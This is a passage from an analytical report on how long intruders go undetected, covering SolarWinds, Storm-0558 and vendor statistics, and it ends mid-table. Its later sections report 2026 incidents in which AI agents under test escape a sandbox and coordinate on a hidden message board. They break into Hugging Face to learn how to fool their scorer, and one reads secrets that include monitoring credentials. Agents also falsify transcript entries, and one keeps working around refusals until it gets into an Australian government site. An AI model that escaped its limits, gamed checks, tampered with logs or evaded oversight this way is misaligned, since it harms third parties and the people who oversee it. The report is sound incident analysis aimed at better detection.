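The claim that logs could not have caught the intruders is therefore too strong. If Wired's sources are right, the Justice Department noticed suspicious traffic within about two months of the first altered update, and other organisations noticed problems as well. But they lacked an explanation, which FireEye needed almost 100 investigators to find. Few victims could have committed that many people to investigating one odd connection.

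If the department's discovery had led somebody to the backdoor by the end of May 2020, the intruders' dwell time at customers who installed the update on 24 March would have been 68 days instead of 264, and customers who had not yet installed it would never have done so. This assumes that investigators in May would have had clues as good as FireEye's, which were a phone that the employee denied registering and an Orion server that held the earliest trace of the intruders.

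## What shortened detection times, and did attackers speed up too?

FireEye caught the SolarWinds intruders because its staff followed up an alert about a phone. Since then, intruders in Mandiant's cases have gone undetected for less time. Security firms usually credit better software, monitoring teams and warnings from outsiders, but attackers also reveal many intrusions themselves by demanding a ransom. Attackers have also become faster, so earlier detection may not prevent more damage.

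### Software on individual computers

Endpoint detection and response software is a plausible cause of shorter dwell times, but the evidence is indirect. Mandiant's yearly medians combine victims who had the software with victims who lacked it.

The better evidence is that intruders try to avoid detection software. Kutscher described them moving in 2023 to edge devices and other platforms that usually lack it, and Mandiant found both spies and criminals hiding from detection in its 2025 cases. According to CrowdStrike, 40 per cent of the flaws that China-linked groups exploited in 2025 were in edge devices. Intruders would have less reason to do this if the software rarely caught anybody. But edge devices also face the internet, and 67 per cent of the flaws those groups exploited gave them immediate access to a system. Intruders might therefore target edge devices regardless of what software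 was running on the computers behind them.

The very long stays also tend to occur where the software cannot run, as in the BRICKSTORM intrusions. But the spies behind those intrusions were skilled and would probably have stayed longer than a typical criminal on any network. Sophos found unprotected computers in 29 per cent of its 2025 cases, but it has no comparable figure for similar companies that had no intrusion.

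The software has probably shortened the stays of intruders who work on ordinary computers and pushed some of the most capable ones to other kinds of devices. That would fit Mandiant's cases, in which far more intrusions now end within a week but a minority still last for months.

### Hired teams that watch day and night

Sophos monitors some companies continuously and also takes emergency calls, so its figures allow a comparison of the two kinds of case, which Mandiant's do not. SC Media's *MDR vs IR* gives the 2024 results, based on 413 cases, and Sophos gives the 2025 results.

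| | Monitored customers | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Median dwell time, 2024 | 1 day | 7 days |
| Median dwell time, 2025 | 2 days | 5 days |
| Share of cases that were ransomware, 2024 | 29% | 65% |

Intruders spent three to six fewer days in the networks of monitored customers. In Sophos (2025), John Shier, the company's field security chief, said that organisations with proactive monitoring "detect attacks faster and experience better outcomes".

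The difference in ransomware does not explain the gap, because ransomware attackers reveal themselves early, which should shorten stays in the emergency group. Excluding ransomware cases raises that group's 2025 median from five days to six. Ransomware may be less common among monitored customers because of the monitoring itself, since a team that removes an intruder before he encrypts anything keeps the incident from becoming a ransomware case.

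How cases reach Sophos matters more. In an invented example, monitoring makes no difference and 100 intruders break into each group. In both groups, 55 stay for one day, 25 for five days and 20 for ten days. Sophos sees all 100 cases among its monitored customers, and their median is one day. In the other group, companies that notice an intruder within a day handle the case themselves and never call Sophos. Sophos sees only the remaining 45 cases, whose median is five days. The monitored group's median would then be four days shorter, even though monitoring had no effect.

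Companies that pay for monitoring may also take more care over passwords and updates. The gap halved between 2024 and 2025, which suggests that the mix of companies in each group matters as well, since monitoring is unlikely to have become half as useful. Sophos had begun to sell emergency help by the hour, which brought in smaller investigations of suspicious email accounts, and these may have lowered the median for emergency cases.

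Sophos' overall median dwell time fell from four days to two in the 2024 data because Sophos had added its monitored customers to the analysis, SecurityBrief UK reported. The median for 2025 was three days, with monitored customers making up 69 per cent of the cases. Sophos describes this as a decrease, although its figure for the previous year was two days.

Round-the-clock cover can help because attackers often strike outside business hours, which Sophos defines as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays. They launched 88 per cent of the ransomware in the other 118 of the week's 168 hours, compared with the 70 per cent expected from an even spread. They also started 37 per cent of attacks between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., which is a sixth of the day.

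If a company reads its alerts only in business hours, it leaves four gaps of 14 hours during the week and one of 62 hours at the weekend. An alert that arrives during a gap waits for half the gap on average. For alerts spread evenly over the week, the average wait is therefore

(4 × 14² + 62²) / (2 × 168) ≈ 13.8 hours.

Continuous cover removes that wait, which saves over half a day on an average alert and up to two and a half days on one that arrives on a Friday evening. This is a solid benefit, but smaller than the gap in Sophos' table. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, before holidays and illness. More than half of the organisations in Sophos' 2025 cases had 250 employees or fewer, and most companies of that size would find it easier to contract an outside team than to employ their own.

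### Warnings from police, agencies and security firms

Warnings from outsiders almost certainly shorten intrusions for the organisations that receive them, which might otherwise have noticed later or not at all. They are less likely to explain the recent trend. Outside bodies reported 43 per cent of Mandiant's cases in 2024 and 34 per cent in 2025, and the median stay in those cases did not change. Warnings from the police and security firms cannot explain all of the longer fall since 2015 either, because Mandiant also counts ransom demands as reports from outsiders.

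A single warning can end many intrusions at once. When FireEye published its findings on SolarWinds, thousands of organisations learned what to look for on the same day. But the warning had to wait for the first discovery, so all of those victims depended on FireEye's staff.

### Ransom notes

Ransom notes are the best-supported cause of short stays, and the one that reflects least well on defenders, because the attackers reveal themselves. The growing share of ransomware probably explains part of the fall in Mandiant's median dwell time in 2023. In its announcement of that year's figures, Mandiant (2024) also took the shorter stays, together with more discoveries by victims' own staff, as a sign that defenders had improved, but stays that ended with a ransom note are not evidence of that.

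Ransomware also seems to have shortened detection times in Asia-Pacific, where the median fell from 33 days to 9 in one year and ransomware made up a larger share of Mandiant's work than in any other region. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the median rose from 20 days to 22. Mandiant suggested that the region was returning to normal after a year in which it had done a lot of work in Ukraine.

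Encryption alerts victims to an intrusion, but this may now be doing less to shorten detection times. Palo Alto Networks found that extortion by encryption declined by 15 per cent in its 2025 cases as more attackers stole data without encrypting anything. A victim whose files still open normally may not notice the theft. Sophos often saw intruders enter quietly, take data and leave without making contact, and it could not identify who was responsible in 84 per cent of its data theft cases.

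Some victims learn that their data was stolen only when the attackers publish it. In nearly half of the ransomware cases where Sophos confirmed a theft, the data appeared online within 19.5 days. If an attacker steals data after 3.3 days, which is typical of Sophos' cases, and publishes it 19.5 days later, a victim who notices nothing before then has a dwell time of about 23 days. In Mandiant's 2025 ransomware cases, the median dwell time was five days when the attacker announced the intrusion. If attackers moved from encrypting data to stealing it without encryption, dwell times could therefore lengthen even if defenders were as good as before.

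### How the State Department caught Storm-0558

In May and June 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The group had obtained a secret key, created in 2016, of the kind Microsoft used to sign the tokens that prove to its email service that a user has logged in. This let the group forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open government and business mailboxes too.

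The US State Department was the first victim to notice the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft Exchange Online. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and industry experts, describes the logging and alerts that the department had and other victims lacked. The department paid for Microsoft's G5 licence, which included MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access. Its security operations centre had used the log to list the applications that normally opened the department's mailboxes, and had written rules, including one called "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when something departed from that pattern.

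The department's staff spotted odd access to its mail systems on 15 June and saw several Big Yellow Taxi alerts the next day. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal. The staff rated the event as moderate but investigated anyway, and contacted Microsoft that Friday. They worked through the holiday weekend and by Monday had established that the intruders had read six accounts, including those of staff preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing.

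The log and the rule were both necessary. Few of the other victims, if any, had bought the licence. The Board also heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to. CISA recreated the group's method of taking email and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. Every victim with the log would have had the evidence, though most might never have read it.

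The length of the stay depends on which victim is being measured.

| Victim | First known access | Discovery | Dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All victims together | 15 May | 15 June | 31 days |
| State Department, as it told the FBI on 21 June | 13 June | 15 June | 2 days |
| Commerce Department, by Microsoft's first account | 21 June | 23 June | 2 days |
| Commerce Department, by later logs | 6 June | 23 June | 17 days |

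The Commerce Department learned of the intrusion from Microsoft. It had no record of past access to its mailboxes because it lacked the licence for those logs, and Microsoft could not supply the record because it had never collected the data. When Microsoft later produced other logs, the department's known dwell time rose from 2 days to 17. The campaign may also have begun before 15 May, its earliest known date. That was 31 days before the State Department discovered the intrusion, and the Board heard that logs normally lasted only 30 days.

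Microsoft could have caught the group without any customer's help. It had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it had no alert for keys that were too old. The Board found that checking for tokens that did not match how Microsoft made its own would probably have stopped or exposed the intrusion. Google records many of the tokens it issues in a database, so it can reject one that it never issued. A rule like this should raise very few false alarms, whereas an unusual application accessing a mailbox may only mean that someone installed new software. Once Microsoft had revoked the stolen key, it had a similar test, because any further use of the key had to be malicious.

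Detection did not end the theft. Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen ordinary passwords or taken over devices, and between 21 and 24 June they read six more State Department accounts. The Board dates the cancellation of the key to 24 June, nine days after the department's first discovery. (It also says that Microsoft found the forged tokens on 26 June, and does not explain the order.)

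Warnings were slower still. Microsoft sent them by email and text message, and some recipients took them for spam. A month before the FBI contacted him, Congressman Don Bacon got an email telling him to change his password. He thought it might be fraudulent, so he changed the password without using its link. The FBI eventually decided to notify every account owner it had identified.

Storm-0558 is the clearest case in which a log and a rule worked, but only one of 22 organisations detected the group. That organisation had years of practice with attacks on its mailboxes, and a CISA team was already searching its network for intruders. We can't tell from this one case how many of the others would have detected the group with the same log.

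### How fast attackers now move

Several firms measure how quickly attackers complete the early stages of an intrusion. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) gives data theft times only for the fastest quarter of Unit 42's cases.

| Stage, timed from first access | Earlier figure | 2025 figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-off to a second criminal group (median) | More than 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds | Mandiant |
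| Spread to a second system, criminal cases (average) | About 48 minutes (2024) | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| First attempt on Active Directory (median) | 11 hours (2024) | 3.4 hours | Sophos |
| Data theft, fastest quarter of cases | 285 minutes (the year before) | 72 minutes | KBI.Media |

Active Directory manages accounts and permissions on most Windows networks, so an intruder who controls it controls much of the organisation. The 48-minute figure is calculated from CrowdStrike's statement that attackers spread 65 per cent faster in 2025. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of first access, according to SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026).

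All four measures fell, but not every drop means that someone worked faster. The hand-off used to take hours because one group broke in and then sold its access. Mandiant found that the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, sometimes automatically. The second group can use its access whenever it likes, so a 22-second hand-off does not necessarily lead to harm within minutes. But defenders no longer have those hours to clean up a minor infection before a more dangerous group arrives.

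Mandiant therefore advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. But in the earlier triage example, 30 of the 102 daily alerts were severe, and the officer read those first. If he had to treat all 102 as severe, he would have a single growing queue again.

Better defence could also make attackers look faster than they are. Suppose ten attackers need one to ten days respectively to steal data, and defenders remove every intruder at the start of day eight. Only the seven fastest succeed, taking four days on average. If defenders instead remove intruders at the start of day four, only three succeed, taking two days on average. The average time to theft halves even though no attacker works faster. This probably has little effect on the time to reach a second system, because few defenders react within half an hour, but it could account for some of the fall in the time to data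 theft.

The firms disagree about AI's role. Palo Alto Networks says it has sped up attacks. Sophos could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker in its 2025 cases, a deepfake video that the target reported immediately. Mandiant still blamed human and systemic failures for the vast majority of successful intrusions. These figures all predate the intrusions that AI agents carried out in 2026.

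Careful attackers take longer to reach their objective. Kutscher reported that in 2023 Mandiant's red teams, which organisations pay to attack them as a test, needed five to seven days on average. The median dwell time that year was 10 days, so a real intruder as quick as a red team would have finished before the median victim noticed.

### When detection comes in time

Let d be the time from first access to detection, which is the dwell time, r the time the defenders then need to shut the intruder out, and h the time from first access to the harm. Detection prevents the harm only if

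d + r < h.

Dwell time statistics measure only the time to detection, d. The response time, r, can be longer, as it was at the State Department, where d was two days and r was nine. Sophos described another slow response, in which attackers sent phishing emails to employees of one company and used the stolen accounts to send a second wave. The company was slow to reset the passwords, and nearly a week later a third wave went out from another stolen account. Sophos' monitoring team stopped the attack before it did much damage, but it had reached more than a fifth of the employees.

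The three quantities can also depend on each other. In Sophos' 2025 cases, detection typically followed data theft by less than two hours. If the theft often sets off the alert, faster attackers shorten dwell time. For example, if attackers reached the theft in 40 hours instead of 79 and detection still followed just as quickly, dwell time would fall from about 81 hours to 42, but the attackers would get just as much data.

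Defenders have more time to respond when an alert is triggered by an earlier step in the attack. Intruders typically attacked Active Directory 3.4 hours into an intrusion, about 75 hours before they stole data. Sophos found that the time from that attempt to detection rose by 16 per cent in a year, so defenders were making less use of this warning sign.

### A ransomware attack

Suppose an intruder enters a network at 11 p.m. on a Friday and starts copying data 72 minutes later, as in Unit 42's fastest cases. If he reaches a second computer after 29 minutes and the software raises an alert immediately, the defenders have 43 minutes before the copying starts.

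If nobody reads alerts at the weekend, nobody sees this one until Monday at 8 a.m., 56 hours after the theft began. A hired team might respond sooner, depending on how busy it is. Under the queue model used earlier, an analyst who is busy 80 per cent of the time takes 24 minutes on average to reach a new alert. She finishes checking it six minutes later, at 11.59 p.m., and has 13 minutes to isolate the computers before the theft starts. If she is busy 95 per cent of the time, the average wait is 114 minutes, and the theft has started before she opens the alert.

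Most attacks leave defenders more time. The next table compares two detection delays, the two-day median for Sophos' monitored customers and Mandiant's 14-day median for all intrusions. It assumes the response takes 12 hours.

| Harm | Time to harm | Detection after 2 days | Detection after 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft, Unit 42's fastest quarter | 72 minutes | 2.5 days late | 14.5 days late |
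| Data theft, Sophos' typical case | 3.3 days | 0.8 days early | 11.2 days late |
| Ransom demand, Mandiant's median | 5 days | 2.5 days early | 9.5 days late |
| Red team's objective | 5 to 7 days | 2.5 to 4.5 days early | 7.5 to 9.5 days late |

A median detection time of 14 days is too slow to stop the attack in any row of the table. Some victims may still be in time, because half of intrusions come to light sooner. But victims learned of only 41.5 per cent of the intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 data within a week, and some of them learned from the ransom note. The share who found the intruder in time to stop a five-day attack must be lower than that.

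Victims who detected an attack too late could once limit the damage by restoring files from backups. Mandiant found ransomware groups deleting backups and attacking the systems needed for recovery, so more victims who detect an attack late now have to pay the ransom or rebuild their systems.

### An espionage operation

Spies often do harm gradually, so detecting them after 14 days can still limit it. Mandiant's median espionage intrusion lasted 122 days in 2025. Suppose a spy copies the same amount of email every day. If the victim detects him on day 14 and needs nine days to remove him, as in the Storm-0558 case, he leaves on day 23 instead of day 122. This prevents 99 of the 122 days of copying, or 81 per cent.

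The benefit is smaller if the spy takes the most valuable material first. If half of the value goes in the first three days and the rest evenly over the next 119, removing him on day 23 protects only 42 per cent of the value. Some information also loses its value on a known date. The intruders were reading State Department mailboxes by 13 June, and the secretary of state visited China from 16 to 21 June, according to the Board's review. Although the department detected the intrusion quickly, it could not keep its preparations for the visit secret, because Microsoft did not cancel the key until 24 June.

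An intruder who waits for a crisis, as Volt Typhoon appears to, gives defenders much more time to respond. If the crisis came four years after the break-in, a victim who took 122 days to notice the intruder would still have more than three and a half years to remove it.

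## Were the logs of AI agents' activity read in time in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The next month, OpenAI discovered that another of its agents had got into an Australian government website in June. Anthropic, Google and Meta have had similar cases during tests.

Intrusions like these are recorded in the victim's logs and in the agent's log, which is held by the company running the agent and often includes the agent's written reasoning. Investigators of human break-ins almost never get the intruder's own notes. In the two cases with precise dates, OpenAI held the relevant agent logs from the start, but its staff did not read them until after the harm.

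### The signals at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI ran them in a sandbox, an environment without direct internet access, where they could install software from an internal package store that ran on Artifactory. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how agents used the store to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

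Agents had been using the store in unintended ways since 20 April, the date of the first unexpected file. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a file it needed for its task but could not reach. Other agents found the note and added their own. On 26 May agents used the store to reach the internet.

OpenAI's staff received four signals, three of them before the breach.

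| Date | Signal | Who had it | What they did | Distance from the breach on 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI describes no action | 46 days before |
| 27 June | Alert from a security monitoring tool about scanning inside the research network | On-call responders | Traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue | 14 days before |
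| 5 July | Alert after the package store crashed | Incident responders | Took the store offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July | 6 days before |
| 19 July | Alert from the monitoring tool about unusual use of internal accounts | Incident responders | Stopped the tests and, on 20 July, linked the agents to the breach | 8 days after |

On 5 July the responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the store. They cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw. The rebuilt store came online early on 6 July. Agents found another way to the internet within 47 hours, and by the evening of 8 July they had a new message board.

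From 11 to 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between 5 and 19 July. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert of 19 July went off because agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, not because of the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and had found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation, so it might have traced the attack to OpenAI without the alert. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

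### Who knew, and why the tests continued

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the open internet. OpenAI itself says only that an internal team saw this, and does not say whether that team told anyone else.

On 27 June, the on-call responders worked out that agents were using the store as an improvised message board and to reach other parts of the network. They still advised that the run did not need to stop, and OpenAI does not explain why. When the store crashed eight days later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or its significance. The responders' findings had not reached the people who would decide whether to restart the tests.

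In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and wrote that there was evidence OpenAI had known of the agents' behaviour and let the evaluations continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* notes that the independent assessment he cited did not establish when OpenAI knew. OpenAI's own report comes closer to supporting his claim, at least about the on-call responders, but it is the only detailed account of the company's internal decisions, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

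Several explanations fit what OpenAI has published. One is that the 27 June alert looked like what analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues called a benign trigger. Scanning a network is suspicious in an office, but these agents were taking a hacking test with the usual safety filters switched off, so a responder could reasonably have taken the scan for part of the test. The message board should have been harder to explain that way.

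The response in July suggests another. The responders treated the crash as a software flaw. They repaired and reported it, then restarted the agents that had exploited it. Repairing the flaw is normally enough to deal with a fault, but these agents kept looking for other ways out. OpenAI now acknowledges that agents' behaviour can fall between its categories of safety and security incident, and it plans to settle who has the authority to pause a test, which suggests this was unclear before.

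Nobody was routinely reading these agent logs, which is the explanation most relevant to dwell time. OpenAI had programs that read models' written reasoning, but it used them mainly on its employees' use of coding agents rather than on research runs. All three alerts came from conventional monitoring, which picked up network scanning, a crashed service and odd account activity. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged the monitoring inadequate because it failed to warn the researchers running the test. OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring to training and evaluation runs.

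Of the five steps from recording an event to stopping an intruder, recording and retention worked, and the failures came in detection, triage and action. In August, OpenAI could still date events from April to the minute, whereas victims of the BRICKSTORM intrusions had often deleted the logs of the break-in.

### Was there time to stop the breach?

Agents reached the internet from the rebuilt store at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and first extracted internal data from Hugging Face about 76.5 hours later, at 04:38 on 11 July. That is close to the 79 hours that Sophos found between the start of a typical attack and the theft of data. On 19 July OpenAI's responders stopped the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. At that speed, an alert in the first 71 hours would have come early enough to stop the tests before the first extraction.

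Later detection would have prevented much less harm. Once agents could run commands on one Hugging Face server, they gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours. On 19 July, the response took five and a half hours. Less than three hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

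Acting on the earlier signals might have prevented the breach, but stopping a single run on 27 June probably wouldn't have been enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs OpenAI started after 7 July, and they would still have had access to the package store. The responders would have had to pause all such tests, or cut them off from shared services, until they understood how agents kept getting out.

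The research model that did most of the work had been in training while the message board and the internet route were open. OpenAI later searched that model's training logs and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. In some cases the training had rewarded agents for such shortcuts. Somebody who followed up the May signal by reading those logs in May or June could have changed what the model learned, as well as closing its route to the internet. Leaving logs unread does not change how an ordinary intruder behaves, but a model in training can learn from behaviour that nobody corrects.

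### What the agent logs contained

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices, mostly on events between 7 and 13 July. The researchers had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

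About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers estimate that about 60 per cent of the messages and files posted on the afternoon of 11 July concerned the attack.

OpenAI's test gave many of the agents problems that nobody could solve in the intended way. They had already worked out how to produce the answers without solving the problems, but they expected the automatic scorer to notice. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

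The logs were far too long for a person to read in full. Reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take 583 hours, or 73 working days. Although the researchers had the messages and transcripts, they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Reading a small sample of the transcripts would probably have been enough to discover that something was wrong. Agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and one reacted to finding the board with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 24,000, the 1,200 on the board made up 5 per cent. A reader who opened 50 transcripts at random would then have had a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one from those 1,200 agents (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

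Early detection would have been harder. A few hours after the first message, only about 50 agents had joined. With 50 among 24,000 agents, the same sample would have had a 10 per cent chance of including one of them. That chance would have grown daily as more agents joined, and the board had existed for more than two days before the first data left Hugging Face.

A rule that flagged messages on the board could have worked better than sampling, because the agents were supposed to be isolated and any message from one to another was a warning sign. Similarly, any use of Microsoft's stolen key was malicious once the company had revoked it. The rule would still have produced some false alarms. OpenAI found that agents sometimes wrote notes into shared systems as a memory aid or to test something, and that other agents came across them later.

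The logs may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents in their data showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained at least one false entry, which recorded a different command from the one that ran. All the falsification they saw was small in scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors eventually saw. The two reports may be describing different copies of the logs, but neither makes this clear.

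In both reports the agents tried to deceive the scorer but showed little sign of trying to hide from people. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents falsified commands but did not alter their written reasoning, and that reasoning made their intentions easy to see. An intruder who knew that a person would read the log would have reason to be more careful.

The investigation also did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or the events in training before July. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though the researchers say that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions was lost. OpenAI did not pay for the work but supplied free access to its models worth about $400,000.

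### The Medicare statistics portal

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched the records of billions of training and evaluation runs for other organisations that its agents had affected, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded that an agent had got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the government agency Services Australia with figures on the country's public health insurance scheme.

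OpenAI had given the agent the harmless task of finding out, from published figures, how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) cites the company's explanation that the agent was an experimental internal model running without the full safeguards of its public products. The agent failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare site. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in UTC), it ran commands on the site's server and retrieved internal files. OpenAI reports no access to patient records.

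The agency learned of the intrusion 84 days later. The delay had three parts.

| Period | Start | End | Length | Share of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody at OpenAI knew | 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | By 12 August | 54 days | 64% |
| OpenAI knew but had not told the agency | 12 August | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | 29 days | 34% |
| The email waited in an inbox | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | 1.5 days | 2% |

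OpenAI may have found the intrusion somewhat before 12 August, which would shorten the first period and lengthen the second. Qubit's *Üdv, az OpenAI biztonsági csapata* (2026), a Hungarian article based on reporting by Guardian Australia, counts 84 days until the email was sent, because it starts from 18 June. When all times are converted to the same time zone, the email was sent after 83 days and read after 84.

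Most of the delay came from agent logs that nobody had read and from OpenAI's decision about when to write to the agency. Much of the criticism, however, was about the inbox OpenAI wrote to, a public address for security tip-offs. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said it received a lot of spam and staff checked it once a day. Reading every message immediately would have saved only a day and a half.

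Reading the agent logs sooner would hardly have prevented the intrusion, because the whole episode took about an hour. A daily review would have come too late, and only a program that could interrupt the agent would have helped. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, relaying Reuters, reports the prime minister's statement that the system repeatedly refused the agent, which kept looking for a way around the barriers. Those refusals and the earlier ones from the health institute were some warning, and the agent log would have contained them.

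Earlier notice would have mattered because anyone else who found the weakness that the agent used could also have exploited it. Services Australia did not confirm the weakness until 15 September, 88 days after the intrusion. If OpenAI had written on 12 August, the agency could probably have fixed it about four weeks sooner.

OpenAI's first account was also incomplete. The company said in its email that a review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its public statement at the end of September listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. Similarly, later logs showed that the Storm-0558 intrusion at the Commerce Department had lasted longer than first thought. The first results of a log search are often too favourable, even when the searcher holds all the records.

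The same review found OpenAI agents on three other Australian sites, but these are weaker cases of intrusion. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, an agent used a public mapping tool that returned some technical files as well as statistics. Agents queried a Victorian health reporting system with an exposed access key, and it is unclear whether the data should have been open. Agents failed to get past access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. A count of "agent intrusions" could include one, two or all four sites, depending on the definition.

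### Why the warning came late

OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have told the agencies sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had been trying to work out a standard for such notices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. He also said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, did not know about the breach when he met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September, although others at the company did. In July, too, the on-call responders knew of the message board but the leaders above them did not.

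The wording of the email may also have slowed the agency. It described a security vulnerability that OpenAI had identified while reviewing its models' activity. Services Australia's security team spent the following days checking whether the vulnerability was real, and the agency's chief information security officer told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". A reader might have moved faster if the email had been headed as a report of a break-in. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, reports that OpenAI's legal and security teams used AI to write parts of the message, although people checked the final version.

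The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear of the incident until nine days after OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public in the week of 21 September, about three months after the intrusion.

No general law obliged OpenAI to report what its agent had done. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But The Next Web notes that this duty starts when a company puts a model on the market, and the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never put on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

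The Australian government ordered a rapid review and on 10 November accepted all 18 of its recommendations, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The government also asked for options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government did not release the findings, so the public does not know what the review concluded about the agency's own logs. Services Australia helped carry out the review.

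A separate parliamentary committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Its final report asks for clear reporting deadlines. It also recommends that regulators should not be able to penalise companies based on information the companies must hand over, though regulators could still investigate independently. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) stresses that none of this changes the law yet.

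OpenAI learned of the Medicare intrusion by searching old logs, and the search produced evidence against the company. If every such discovery led to a fine, companies would have a reason to search less or delete logs sooner. The protection from penalties addresses this problem. A failure-to-prevent offence could have the same effect as such fines unless it also punished companies that did not search their logs.

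### Cases at other companies and on American sites

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates Anthropic's disclosure to 30 July and describes misconfigured tests going back to April. If the earliest of these breaches happened in April, the public learned of it at least 91 days later.

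Anthropic probably found its cases by looking back, as OpenAI did. Its head of safeguards, David Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company had been investigating at length since the Hugging Face attack and had found no breaches of Australian government systems.

bzh.life reports that a Google Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a security test in May 2026. The outlet calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's tests began earlier. It doesn't say when the intrusion was discovered, so the dwell time is unknown. The dwell time in Meta's case is also unknown.

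On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with US government sites, including two belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission, where they collected public information. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, relaying the Associated Press, adds that an outside research laboratory, Transluce, found a simple, unsuccessful attack by AI agents on a site of the Education Department's civil rights office. Transluce believes the agents came from OpenAI. It also found uncontrolled activity on other federal and state sites, and nobody can yet attribute some of that activity with confidence.

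### The cases side by side

In this table, "noticed first" refers to the first party to recognise the intrusion or attempt. A dash marks a detail missing from the cited accounts.

| Case | First access | Noticed first | Discovery | Dwell time | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
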